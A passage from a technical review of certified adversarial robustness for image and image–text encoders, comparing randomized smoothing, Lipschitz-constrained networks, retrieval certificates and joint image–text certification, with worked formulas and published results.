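6. Compute R = σ(Φ⁻¹($S_{\text{low}}$) − Φ⁻¹((1 + c)/2)). If the result is not positive, the image has no certificate at this tolerance.
7. In operation, embed each incoming image by averaging over noisy copies with the same σ and the same two networks.

Step 4 takes nearly all the computing time. Testing 2,500 images with 10,000 copies each requires 25 million encoder runs per noise level. Xia and colleagues give timings only for small numbers of copies, on a system whose encoder feeds a language model that writes captions. On one RTX A6000 graphics card, a caption took 0.53 seconds with one noisy copy, 0.89 with 8 and 4.04 with 64. If each additional copy took as long as it did between 8 and 64 copies, 10,000 would take roughly nine minutes per image, though larger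 batches could shorten this.

The other methods need similar amounts of computation. Center smoothing uses 10,000 samples to find the centre and normally a million more to certify it, and Kumar and Goldstein report one to three minutes per input. Pautov and colleagues needed 0.5 seconds for 10,000 samples and 4.7 seconds for 100,000, but their network was small, with four convolutional layers.

A certifier can do this work once for a fixed collection, but step 7 delays every request, which is why Xia and colleagues used only 8 copies in their captioning system. The theorem describes the exact average, and an average of 8 copies can differ noticeably from it. If the exact average has a length of 0.82, the lowest value that the worked example allows, its typical distance from an average of n copies is √(1 − 0.82²)/√n, or 0.20 for 8 copies and 0.006 for 10,000.

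An attacker can exploit the larger error by submitting the same picture repeatedly until the random noise favours the target. Using the same 8 noise patterns every time would prevent this, but the attacker could then compute a perturbation against those patterns, a case the theorem does not cover. To have the certified property, a system needs enough copies per request to make the sampling error small compared with the tolerance, and the certifier has to subtract the remaining error from the bound.

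## Bounding the embedding through the encoder's Lipschitz constant

Smoothing needs thousands of noisy copies of each image. A certifier who can design the encoder can instead give it a known Lipschitz constant L, so that a perturbation of ℓ2 norm ε moves the embedding by at most Lε. This bound holds with certainty for every image, and computing the embedding takes one run of the encoder.

### Multiplying the layers

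A network applies its layers in sequence, so each layer can amplify what the previous one has already amplified. If layer k has constant $L_k$, then

$$L\le L_1L_2\cdots L_K$$

For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the Lipschitz constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with 0, has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

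This product can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Take three layers that each handle two numbers, with ReLU in between. The first layer multiplies the numbers by 3 and 0.5, the second by 0.5 and 3, and the third by 3 and 0.5. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 3, so the product is 27. But the second layer halves the number that the first one tripled, so the whole network multiplies the two numbers by at most 4.5 and 0.75, and its true constant is 4.5. With an embedding tolerance of 0.316, the product gives a certified radius of 0.012, while the true constant gives 0.070. If the pattern continues for 12 layers, the product is 531,441 and the true constant is 11.4.

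Trained networks have much larger products. *CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) reports about 2,500 for a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, 1.4 × 10¹³ for a small vision transformer trained on the same digits, and 1.6 × 10²⁸ for a transformer trained on small photographs. With a product of 1.4 × 10¹³, a tolerance of 0.316 gives a radius of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, whereas one brightness step is 0.004. The networks are probably far less sensitive than this, because they would reach the product only if the most amplified directions lined up in every layer.

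### Tracking a range for every value

Interval bound propagation replaces the single amplification factor with a range for each value in the network. It starts from the range allowed for each pixel, works out the lowest and highest value that each unit in the first layer can take, and passes these ranges to the next layer. The method suits ℓ∞ budgets, which limit each pixel to a range, and it uses information about the particular image. For example, if a unit's whole range is negative, ReLU outputs 0 for every permitted perturbation.

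The method's bounds loosen with depth because it computes a separate range for each value, without tracking how the values depend on each other. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and let a layer compute $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$. Either result can reach 1.41, but the ranges also allow both to reach it at once, which is impossible because the first does so only when $x_1=x_2=1$, and the second is then 0. Applying the same layer again restores $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly, but their computed ranges run from −2 to 2. After 12 layers, they run from −64 to 64.

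The layer product is exactly 1 for this network because the layer preserves lengths. The two methods therefore fail in different cases. BCP, a training method that Gupta and Verma use for comparison, combines a global ball with a local box.

### Why standard attention has no global constant

Many image encoders, including CLIP's best ones, are vision transformers. They cut the image into patches, represent each patch by a vector called a token, and use attention layers to replace each token with a weighted average of all tokens. In standard attention, the weights depend on dot products between tokens, which multiply the input by itself, so the layer becomes steeper as its input grows.

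Three tokens that are single numbers, 0, a and −a, are enough to show this. Let the weights be proportional to the exponential of the product of two tokens. The first token's products are all 0, so it gets the plain average, which is 0. If the first token now changes slightly, its output changes at a rate of

$$\frac{1+2a^2}{3}$$

The rate is 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, so no single L holds for every input. Pixel brightness is limited, so the rate is bounded on actual images, but that bound can still be far too large for a useful certificate.

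*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a survey of networks with bounded Lipschitz constants, describes several replacements for standard attention. One computes the attention weights from squared distances instead of dot products. Its Lipschitz constant is finite but grows with the number of tokens. Gupta and Verma put this kind of attention into 14 transformers already trained on ImageNet, then alternated between shrinking the models' weights and restoring each layer's original outputs. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (0.14), they certified 21.7% and 17.3% of images for the two smallest models and none for the other 12. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

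### Layers that cannot stretch

The layer product is most useful when no layer can stretch its input. Designers therefore favour orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Because they scale every direction by a factor of 1, these matrices do not cause the losses in the three-layer example.

Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to get such layers. A penalty during training can push matrices toward orthogonality, but they usually end up only approximately orthogonal. A formula can convert any matrix that training produces into one that cannot stretch its input. The training algorithm can also move from one orthogonal matrix to another, so that the constraint holds at every step.

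The limits that meaning places on L still apply, so training has to create large differences between images within the allowed rate of change.

### LipSim, a certified image embedding

The fullest worked example for embeddings is *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023), which judges how similar two images look. It imitates DreamSim, a model that joins the embeddings of three vision transformers (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP) and matches human judgements of similarity well. DreamSim has no useful Lipschitz bound, so Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to reproduce its behaviour. The network has 20 convolutional and 7 fully connected layers and was trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs.

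They then trained it further on NIGHT, a collection of image triplets in which people chose which of two variations looks more like a reference image. This stage required a minimum gap, called a margin, between the two variations' similarities to the reference.

The certificate requires embeddings of length 1, but dividing a vector by its length can break the Lipschitz bound. For example, the vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are 0.14 apart, and dividing each by its length moves them to 1.41 apart, ten times as far. LipSim instead projects onto the unit ball, which shortens any vector longer than 1 and leaves shorter ones alone. This never increases a distance, but it produces length 1 only if the raw vector was at least that long. LipSim adds a fixed vector to make short outputs less likely, and abstains when the result is still too short, which never happened on NIGHT.

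Even if the clean image's raw vector has a length of at least 1, a perturbation could shorten it to below 1 and force the system to abstain. Since the raw vector moves by at most ε, a certifier can rule this out by requiring a clean length of at least 1 + ε.

For a reference image x and two variations $x_0$ and $x_1$, let $x_1$ be the more similar one. The difference between the two similarities is the dot product of f(x) with $f(x_1)-f(x_0)$. A perturbation of x changes f(x) by at most ε, so it changes the difference by at most $\varepsilon\|f(x_1)-f(x_0)\|$. The certified radius is therefore

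$$R=\frac{f(x)\cdot f(x_1)-f(x)\cdot f(x_0)}{\|f(x_1)-f(x_0)\|}$$

If the similarities are 0.90 and 0.80 and the variations have similarity 0.85 to each other, then R = 0.1/0.548 = 0.18. A general formula for classifiers with two scores gives only 0.05, because it does not use the distance between the two variations.

The table shows how often the model agreed with people on NIGHT, where guessing would give 50%. The last three columns count only correct answers that no perturbation of the stated ℓ2 size can change.

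| Model | Margin in training | No attack | Certified at 0.14 | At 0.28 | At 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.05 | 96.2% | – | – | – |
| LipSim | 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| LipSim | 0.4 | 83.3% | 65.4% | 43.7% | 21.1% |
| LipSim | 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

The certificate lowers agreement with people by at least 10 percentage points, and by more with the settings that give the best certification. Accuracy also fell from 99.0% to 85.3% on an easier task, recognising ten ImageNet classes from the nearest stored embeddings.

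Under an actual attack of norm 0.5, DreamSim's agreement dropped to 46% and LipSim's only to 83%. LipSim's result is far above the certified figures at norm 0.42, so either the bound is loose or the attack missed many perturbations that would have succeeded.

### Why rescaling gains nothing

The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to the encoder's Lipschitz constant L. Dividing every output of the encoder by 10 makes L ten times smaller but shrinks every margin by the same factor, so the radius doesn't change. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) note in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* that any encoder with constant L is equivalent to multiplying the image by L and then applying an encoder with constant 1, so a larger constant only rescales the input.

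CLIP does this kind of rescaling when it multiplies cosine similarities by a fixed number before turning them into probabilities. *How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025) notes that this number is the Lipschitz constant of the resulting scores with respect to the text embedding. This number also multiplies the best label's lead, so the radius stays the same.

For angles, the ratio that counts is the one between the possible movement and the length of the raw vector. If z(x) is the embedding before it is scaled to length 1, a perturbation of norm ε can turn it by at most an angle θ with

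$$\sin\theta=\frac{L\varepsilon}{\|z(x)\|}$$

provided that Lε is smaller than ‖z(x)‖. With L = 1, a raw length of 5 and ε = 1, the limit is 12 degrees. LipSim's projection discards the raw length, and its general bound would allow 60 degrees for the same image. Making all raw vectors longer by adding a fixed vector is no shortcut, though, because it also pulls the directions of different images together.

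The ratio also explains why comparing certified radii can be misleading. With the threshold of 0.5 that Xia and colleagues used, every LipSim embedding of length 1 has a certified radius of 1.0, about twice the average they reported for smoothed CLIP. Yet no LipSim version certified much more than a quarter of the NIGHT judgements at a radius of 0.42. A certified radius at a fixed similarity threshold is therefore weak evidence of whether the embedding can still separate the images that matter.

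### Smoothing is also a Lipschitz constraint

The two methods are related because smoothing also gives a Lipschitz bound. Let h be any function of an image with values between 0 and 1, and let $\hat h(x)$ be its average over copies of x with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Brau and colleagues cite a known result that $\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))$ has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function from the smoothing formulas. If h indicates whether a copy gets a certain label, this result gives the radius of Cohen and colleagues. If h is the rescaled similarity to the clean embedding, it gives the cosine bound of Xia and colleagues.

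Smoothing therefore limits the Lipschitz constant by averaging. Since the average embedding has a constant of 0.80/σ, noise with σ = 0.8 would give any encoder a constant of 1, but noise that strong would obscure most photographs. LipSim has to meet the same limit without noise, which helps explain its loss of accuracy.

### Larger networks, and the missing image–text encoder

Until recently, most networks with Lipschitz constant 1 were small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained classifiers with up to 2 billion parameters by keeping the matrices orthogonal throughout training. The network combines information from different parts of an image by shifting some values to neighbouring positions, instead of using attention or convolution. This shift preserves lengths exactly.

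On ImageNet, the largest model reached 57.0% accuracy and certified 41.2% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. A version trained for a radius of 1 reached 41.0% accuracy and certified 22.4%, while the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison certified 14.2%. Certified accuracy was still rising with network width. But Cohen and colleagues had certified 49% at a radius of 0.5 with smoothing in 2019, so a large gap remains between Lipschitz networks and smoothing.

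Hu and colleagues leave training on image–text pairs to future work, and as of October 2026 no published image–text encoder seems to have a Lipschitz constant fixed by its design. Ghazanfari and colleagues also trained a version of LipSim to imitate OpenCLIP alone, but they tested it only on images. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) certifies models that link images and text, but gets its Lipschitz bound by smoothing the image encoder.

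If an attacker can change only the image, the text embeddings are fixed vectors, so an ordinary transformer can compute them. Only the image encoder needs a small Lipschitz constant, and no such encoder is yet accurate enough to match captions.

### Checking the constant

The certified radius is inversely proportional to L, so an estimate of L that is too low makes the radius too large. Many programs estimate each layer's spectral norm by the power method, which approaches the true value from below. Underestimating the norm by 1% in each of 30 layers would inflate the radius by about 35%. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach from above. They also describe a certifier that, because of errors in its code, certified 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust, although attacks succeeded on far more than the remaining 1.58%.

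The Lipschitz constants of the activation functions need checking too. Gupta and Verma use GELU in their transformers and read its constant off a graph as 1.12. Its steepest slope is actually 1.129, so their bound could be about 10% too low over 12 layers.

Sampling cannot prove an encoder's Lipschitz constant. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) prove that a classifier that is robust within radius ε in the embedding space is robust within radius ε/L in image space, if the encoder has Lipschitz constant L around the image. They trained the encoder by adding random noise to images and penalizing it when the embedding moved too far. Random noise can miss the direction in which the embedding moves most, so they call the resulting robustness empirical rather than certified.

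### When to choose this method over smoothing

For an existing image–text encoder, smoothing is the practical choice. It needs no change to the attention layers, and Gupta and Verma's conversion gave no certified robustness for the larger transformers. Smoothing has also achieved higher certified accuracy on ImageNet, so it suits applications that can run the encoder many times per image.

A Lipschitz encoder is more attractive when the owner can train a new model, a small radius is enough, and requests must be answered quickly. Detecting copied photographs is a plausible case, because it compares images only with other images. The result is also deterministic, so submitting the same picture repeatedly does not help an attacker.

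A system can also combine a Lipschitz bound with randomized smoothing. Zeng and colleagues made the early layers of a classifier orthogonal and added noise only after them, so each noisy copy passed only through the later layers. The certified radius for the image is the radius at the output of the early layers divided by the Lipschitz constant of those layers. (The printed theorem uses the constant of the later layers, but the proof uses that of the early ones.) On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, this cut the time per certificate from 100 to 48 seconds, but it also lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 69.7% and the average radius from 0.65 to 0.53. On CIFAR-10, making more layers orthogonal saved more time but lowered accuracy further.

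## Turning an embedding bound into a guarantee against a chosen target

A cosine bound limits how far an attacker can turn an image's embedding, but not in which direction. Whether it stops the attacker from matching the image to a chosen text depends on the angles between the image, that text and the competing texts. Images are usually at a large angle from even their correct texts, so the bound has to be much tighter than the threshold of 0.5 in the published certificates.

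### How close the target can come

Let z be the clean embedding, z′ the attacked one and t the target text, all of length 1. Suppose a certificate guarantees $z\cdot z'\ge\gamma$, so that z′ lies within an angle Δ = arccos γ of z. If the target is at an angle α from z, with cosine a, the attacker does best by turning the embedding straight toward it, which leaves an angle of α − Δ. The highest possible similarity to the target is

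$$\cos(\alpha-\Delta)=\gamma a+\sqrt{(1-\gamma^2)(1-a^2)}$$

as long as Δ is smaller than α. If Δ is larger, the attacker can stop exactly at the target, and the limit is 1.

Xia and colleagues prove the same formula for embeddings at the edge of the permitted region. It does not hold for the whole region when the target is close. For example, with a = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 it gives 0.83, which is less than the similarity before any attack.

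Zhang and colleagues call the similarity of true pairs organic alignment. In ImageBind it averages 0.288, while a random target starts at 0.089, or 85 degrees away. The table shows how close an attacker could get to the target under different guarantees.

| Guaranteed similarity to the clean embedding (γ) | Largest turn | Highest similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60° | 0.907 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.669 |
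| 0.90 | 26° | 0.514 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.396 |
| 0.98 | 11° | 0.285 |

With γ = 0.5, the embedding could be three times as similar to the false label as photographs normally are to their true labels. Keeping its similarity to the false label below 0.288 requires γ of about 0.98.

That is the right requirement for the online shop, where the dishonest seller's picture must exceed a fixed similarity, here 0.288. The same calculation applies to a generator with a fixed limit on similarity to the target.

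### When the attacker changes the query image

If the attacker changes the image a user submits, the image's similarities to all the texts change together. Let $t_y$ be the correct text, which ranks first for the clean image, and let $t_k$ be a competitor. Their similarities to z are $a_y$ and $a_k$, and their similarity to each other is ρ.

The competitor catches up when $z'\cdot t_y=z'\cdot t_k$, which is the same as $z'\cdot(t_y-t_k)=0$. The vectors that satisfy this equation form a flat boundary perpendicular to $t_y-t_k$. The angle β between z and the boundary depends on how much of z points along that difference:

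$$\sin\beta=\frac{z\cdot(t_y-t_k)}{\|t_y-t_k\|}=\frac{a_y-a_k}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}$$

The last step uses $\|t_y-t_k\|^2=2-2\rho$. The correct text stays ahead if the embedding turns by less than β, so the guaranteed similarity has to exceed cos β, which is

$$\gamma=\sqrt{1-\frac{(a_y-a_k)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}$$

Xia and colleagues calculate this threshold for every competitor and use the highest one.

Assume the two texts have a similarity of 0.7, and use ImageBind's averages for the other two similarities. The correct text leads by 0.288 − 0.089 = 0.199, so sin β = 0.199/0.775 = 0.257. The boundary is 14.9 degrees away, so γ must be above 0.966.

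This is slightly easier to meet than 0.98 because the two texts are related. Turning the image embedding directly toward the wrong text by 11.6 degrees raises its similarity to that text to 0.288, but also raises its similarity to the correct text to about 0.42. The smallest turn that changes the result moves the embedding away from the correct text and toward the wrong one at the same time. The two similarities are then equal at only 0.195, so a wrong text can rank first even when its similarity to the image is low.

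An encoder with a Gaussian robustness score of S = 0.96 gets no certificate this way. CLIP has about this score at σ = 0.25 with the denoiser and mapper. Putting the new threshold into the radius formula for Feature-Space Smoothing gives

$$R=0.25\,\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.96)-\Phi^{-1}(0.983)\big)=0.25\,(1.751-2.125)=-0.09$$

A negative radius means that the proof fails even without an attack. The average noisy embedding has a similarity of 0.92 to the clean one, so judging only by S, the noise alone may have turned the embedding by 23 degrees, and the boundary is only 14.9 degrees away. A positive radius would require S above 0.983.

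These figures illustrate the calculation and do not describe a real system. The image–text similarities come from ImageBind and the score from CLIP, and the similarity between the texts is an assumption.

### Smoothing the difference between two texts

The cosine route fails here because it discards the direction in which noise moves the embedding. Only one number decides between $t_y$ and $t_k$, namely the projection of the embedding on their difference. Let $w=(t_y-t_k)/\|t_y-t_k\|$, and give every possible image u the score

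$$h(u)=\tfrac12\big(1+f(u)\cdot w\big)$$

This score lies between 0 and 1, so the argument behind the cosine bound applies to it unchanged. Let m be the average lead of $t_y$ over $t_k$ across noisy copies of the clean image. The average score is then

$$p=\frac12\left(1+\frac{m}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

and a perturbation of size ε cannot push it below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ). The smoothed embedding prefers the correct text whenever its average score is above one half, so the certified radius against this competitor is

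$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

If the lead under noise is still 0.199, then p = 0.628, and σ = 0.25 gives a radius of 0.08. If the lead shrank by 8%, the radius would be 0.075. This example again combines figures from different models for illustration, and a real certifier would have to measure the lead under noise.

The radius is small, but the cosine bound gave no radius at the same noise level. This method requires a separate calculation for every competitor, and the guarantee is the smallest result. Each calculation takes little compute, because m is the dot product of the average embedding with $t_y-t_k$. The certifier can store one average vector per image and compute a radius for any pair of texts later.

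A system that only has to choose a text can often get a larger certified radius by voting. If $t_y$ beats every other text on 90% of the noisy copies, the formula for smoothed classifiers gives a radius of 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A small lead on every copy can give the same average as large leads on some copies and large deficits on others, so a guarantee based on the average has to hold in the second case too. A vote count measures how consistent the lead is. However, voting produces only a label, so it doesn't help a generator that needs an embedding.

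### Certified results on ImageNet and COCO

Xia and colleagues tested the cosine route on two tasks. In the first, CLIP or SigLIP 2 had to assign photographs to 50 ImageNet classes. In the second, the model had to find a photograph's caption in the standard 5,000-image test split of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with several captions each. The last two columns show the percentage of images with a correct result that no perturbation of the stated ℓ2 size should be able to change.

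| Task | Encoder | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CLIP | 0.5 | 95.9% | 79.0% | 72.6% |
| ImageNet | SigLIP 2 | 0.5 | 97.7% | 85.6% | 81.3% |
| COCO | CLIP | 0.125 | 56.1% | 16.8% | 0.0% |
| COCO | CLIP | 0.25 | 56.1% | 10.8% | 9.3% |
| COCO | CLIP | 0.5 | 56.1% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| COCO | SigLIP 2 | 0.25 | 67.7% | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| COCO | SigLIP 2 | 0.5 | 67.7% | 10.5% | 7.1% |

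The main reason for the gap is the retrieval margin, the lead of the correct item over the best competitor. For ImageNet, Xia and colleagues used labelled pictures of the same 50 classes to train an extra layer that converts the CLIP embedding into a new vector and compares it with one learned prototype per class. Training separates the prototypes, so the new vector can move a long way without reaching a boundary. The ImageNet figures are certificates for CLIP with this layer attached, and they would not apply when a user types in labels.

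COCO retrieval uses the original embeddings, and many COCO captions describe similar scenes, so the best wrong caption is often nearly as similar to the photograph as the right one. If the right caption's similarity to the photograph is higher by only 0.02, and the two captions have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, the boundary is 2.6 degrees away and the cosine route needs γ above 0.999. More noise therefore hurts retrieval at small radii, although it increased CLIP's average radius in the test of the embeddings themselves.

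On ImageNet, an ordinary smoothed classifier that votes on the label did about as well, with 73.3% for CLIP at a radius of 0.5. That figure allows for sampling error, unlike those in the table.

The COCO percentages need independent confirmation, because they are hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. Certifying an image at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25 requires Φ⁻¹(S) to be at least 2 + Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2). In the test of CLIP's embeddings on ImageNet, almost no image had a Φ⁻¹(S) above 2.67. A photograph with that value could be certified only if the nearest boundary were at least 60 degrees away, which is implausible when the competing captions are this close. COCO photographs could have higher scores, but Xia and colleagues trained the denoiser and mapper on ImageNet, which makes that less likely.

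Another pair of figures is inconsistent. For CLIP at σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.125, the paper certifies 19.6% of images for first place but only 17.3% for the top five. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because a caption guaranteed to come first is also guaranteed to be in the top five. Xia and colleagues plan to release their code, and it may help explain both problems.

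### Why new wording is hard to certify

With a fixed list of texts, the certifier can calculate the angle to every boundary and use the smallest. If users can type anything, they will eventually type something very close to the correct text.

The margin between paraphrases is small. If two texts have a similarity of 0.99, their vectors are 0.14 apart, and a photograph's similarity to one cannot exceed its similarity to the other by more than 0.14. The lead is usually much smaller, because most of the difference between two wordings has little to do with the photograph. With a lead of 0.002, the photograph's embedding is 0.8 degrees from the boundary, and the direct calculation gives a radius of 0.004 at σ = 0.25.

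If both texts are true, it does not matter which ranks first, so the certifier can put them in one group and measure the lead only over texts outside it. But "a leather handbag" and "an imitation leather handbag" may be embedded just as close together, and a shop needs to tell them apart. Someone has to judge the meaning of every new text to group it, and an automatic rule based on similarity would merge some texts that mean different things.

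The alternative is to issue a new certificate whenever the texts change. Nirala, Joshi and colleagues call this Open Vocabulary Certification in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023). They certify CLIP's label by voting over 100,000 noisy copies of the image. Embedding those copies takes almost all the time, but the embeddings do not depend on the labels, so the certifier can store them. When new labels arrive, it only has to compute the dot products and count the votes again.

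This gives exactly the same radius as starting from scratch. For CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, it cut the time per ImageNet photograph from 67 seconds to 1.4. But it requires about 205 megabytes of storage per photograph, or 100 gigabytes for 500.

To save space, Nirala and colleagues also tried replacing the stored embeddings with a multivariate normal distribution, which records only their average and how their coordinates vary together. The distribution takes up 8.4 megabytes and makes certification about 137 times as fast as with the standard method. But the real embeddings may not follow a normal distribution, and at larger radii the approximation sometimes gave a radius larger than the certified one.

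Reducing the top label's estimated probability by 1% corrected this in nearly all the tests. The correction is unproven because nobody has bounded the approximation's error, so the shortened radius is a well-tested estimate rather than a certificate. A certifier could use it to select promising images and then confirm them with real noisy copies.

Their experiments also show that a certificate for one wording should not be applied to another just because the two have similar embeddings. They compared the sentence templates that CLIP users fill with class names. On the same photograph, the share of votes for the top label could differ widely even between templates with a cosine similarity above 0.98.

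Comparing the votes themselves does work. If two templates disagree on at most a fraction ζ of noisy copies, and the first gives the top label a probability of at least p, the second gives it at least p − ζ. With p = 0.90, ζ = 0.01 and σ = 0.25, the radius falls from 0.32 to 0.31. Nirala and colleagues estimated the disagreement from 10,000 copies. At σ = 0.25, only about 30% of the photographs they tested had a known template that agreed closely enough.

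All these radii apply after CLIP's preprocessing, which stretches the brightness scale by a factor of about 3.7, so a radius of 0.5 equals about 0.13 on the ordinary 0-to-1 scale. Nirala and colleagues found that CLIP's certified robustness on the ordinary scale was very limited.

### Certified nearest-neighbour retrieval

Searches over stored images often compare distances instead of cosines. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) certifies that the nearest stored image still belongs to the right class after an attack on the query. Its margin d is the distance from the query's embedding to the nearest image from a wrong class, minus the distance to the nearest one from the right class.

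If the embedding moves by less than d/2, the right image stays closer than any wrong image, because the distance to the right image grows by less than d/2 and the distance to any wrong image shrinks by less than d/2. Another image of the right class may become the closest, which does no harm.

Wu and colleagues average the embeddings of noisy copies and prove that a perturbation of size ε moves this average by at most 2(2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1). Setting this equal to d/2 gives the radius

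$$R=2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac12+\frac d8\right)$$

Two averages of unit vectors are never more than 2 apart, so d is at most 2 and the radius can never exceed 1.35σ.

The half-margin rule is simple, but it can allow much less movement than the distance to the boundary. In the ImageBind illustration, the image is 1.193 from the correct text and 1.350 from the wrong one. The rule allows a movement of 0.078, although the boundary between the two texts is 0.257 away. It therefore gives a radius of 0.02, while using the difference between the texts gives 0.08. The shortfall is this large because both texts are far from the image. It is smaller between photographs of the same product, whose embeddings are close together.

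Wu and colleagues also account for sampling error. With probability 1 − α, the average of n unit vectors with k coordinates is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\ln\big((k+1)/\alpha\big)}{3n}}$$

of the true average. Because this limits the error of the whole vector, it also covers texts that someone writes after the sampling. It therefore suits a certifier who stores one average embedding per image. With 768 coordinates, 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the error is at most 0.019, which would reduce the radius of 0.08 in the text illustration by less than a tenth.

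They tested the method on a collection of 120,053 product photographs, with 1,000 product classes that the encoder had not seen in training. Training the encoder on noisy photographs improved the certified results at every noise level. With σ = 1 and 10,000 copies per image, the sampling correction was larger than the margin for 14% of the correctly matched queries, so those queries got no certificate. With 100,000 copies, this share fell to about 4%, and each image took about three minutes.

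The certificate assumes that the stored images stay fixed, so it does not cover an attacker who adds or alters one. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* addresses this case for classifiers that compare an image with a few labelled examples of each class. Its method drops the largest and smallest distances before averaging the rest, which limits how far a few altered examples can shift the result. On one set of ImageNet photographs, 92% of test images kept a correct label no matter how an attacker changed three of the examples.

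### When both the image and the text can change

All the guarantees so far assume that the texts are fixed. If an attacker can also edit a text, and the system has separate encoders for images and texts, adding the angle bounds for the two embeddings limits how much closer they can get. For example, if the image's embedding and the target text's embedding can each turn by at most 5 degrees, the angle between them can shrink by at most 10 degrees. In the ImageBind example, that would raise their similarity from 0.089 to at most 0.26. This requires a separate bound on how far changes of words can turn the text's embedding.

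Angles between embeddings do not help with a model that reads the image and text together and returns a decision. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that separate certificates for the two inputs do not together give a joint certificate. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replaces tokens in the text, then calculates the worst case for changes to both inputs together.

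Let p be the probability of the correct verdict under this noise. Let q(v) be the probability that the original text turns into the noisy version v, let q′(v) be the same probability for the altered text, and let λ(v) = q′(v)/q(v). For an image perturbation of size ε, the certifier finds the number κ that solves

$$\sum_v q(v)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}+\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{\kappa}{\lambda(v)}\right)=p$$

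The probability of the correct verdict after the attack is then at least

$$\sum_v q'(v)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}+\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{\kappa}{\lambda(v)}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

The certifier keeps the lowest result across all permitted changes to the text. It either repeats this calculation for each change or uses the symmetry of the noise to avoid doing so.

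A small example shows why the joint calculation is necessary. Let p = 0.9 and ε = σ, and suppose text noise can produce only two versions, A and B. The original text becomes A with probability 0.9, and the altered text becomes A with probability 0.55. If only the image changes, the correct verdict has a probability of at least Φ(1.28 − 1) = 0.61. If only the text changes, it has a probability of at least 0.55. A majority vote is therefore safe against either change alone, but when both change, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.46, which is too low to guarantee a correct majority.

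Delattre and colleagues applied the method to LLaVA-Guard, a model that flags unsafe content. They collected 400 internet memes whose image and text LLaVA-Guard classified as safe separately but unsafe together. The attacker could change the image and add tokens at the end of the text. Among 100 memes for which at least one method gave a certificate, the average image radius was 3.99 when the text was fixed and 3.76 when the attacker could add one token. With noise of σ = 0.5 and an image radius of 0.5, 38% of the verdicts were certifiably stable with three added tokens, and almost none were with five.

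These radii are much larger than those for CLIP mainly because the filter uses a very low threshold. It flags a meme if the model would classify more than 0.0046% (about one in 22,000) of noisy copies as unsafe. For a fixed text, a threshold this low adds 3.91σ to the radius that a majority vote would give. The guarantee prevents an attacker from getting an unsafe meme past the filter, but does not prevent false alarms on harmless ones.

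Text is much harder to protect if the attacker can replace tokens anywhere. In that setting, the joint method certified an average of only 0.33 replacements, compared with 1.02 when the image was fixed, because changing one or two words can often change the verdict. The proof works for any score between 0 and 1, so it could also apply to a rescaled similarity between an image and a text, but Delattre and colleagues tested it only on classifiers.

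## Testing whether a stable embedding has the right meaning across modalities

All the bounds above limit how far an attack can move an image's embedding. They are useful only if the unattacked embedding has the right meaning, and a certificate computed from images alone cannot show that.

### Rotating every image embedding

Let Q be a rotation of the embedding space, so that $Q^{\mathsf T}Q=I$, and let a new image encoder return $g(x)=Qf(x)$ for every image x. The text encoder stays the same. For any two images,

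$$g(x)\cdot g(x')=f(x)^{\mathsf T}Q^{\mathsf T}Q\,f(x')=f(x)\cdot f(x')$$

Applying the same rotation to every image embedding doesn't change the cosine similarity between any two images or the encoder's Lipschitz constant. The average of the rotated embeddings is the rotated average, so Feature-Space Smoothing gives the original and rotated encoders the same score S, cosine bound and certified radius.

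But Q can ruin the match with texts. The simplest example is the half-turn, Q = −I, which is a true rotation when the number of coordinates is even. It flips the sign of every image–text similarity, so the texts rank in reverse order and the best match comes last. With ImageBind's averages, similarity to a correct label falls from 0.288 to −0.288, while similarity to a random label falls only from 0.089 to −0.089.

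A rotation loses no information, so someone with enough matching pairs could estimate and undo it. A constant encoder returns the same vector for every image, which discards all information about the image and can't be undone. S is 1 and the certified radius is infinite because the embedding never changes, but any given text matches every image equally well.

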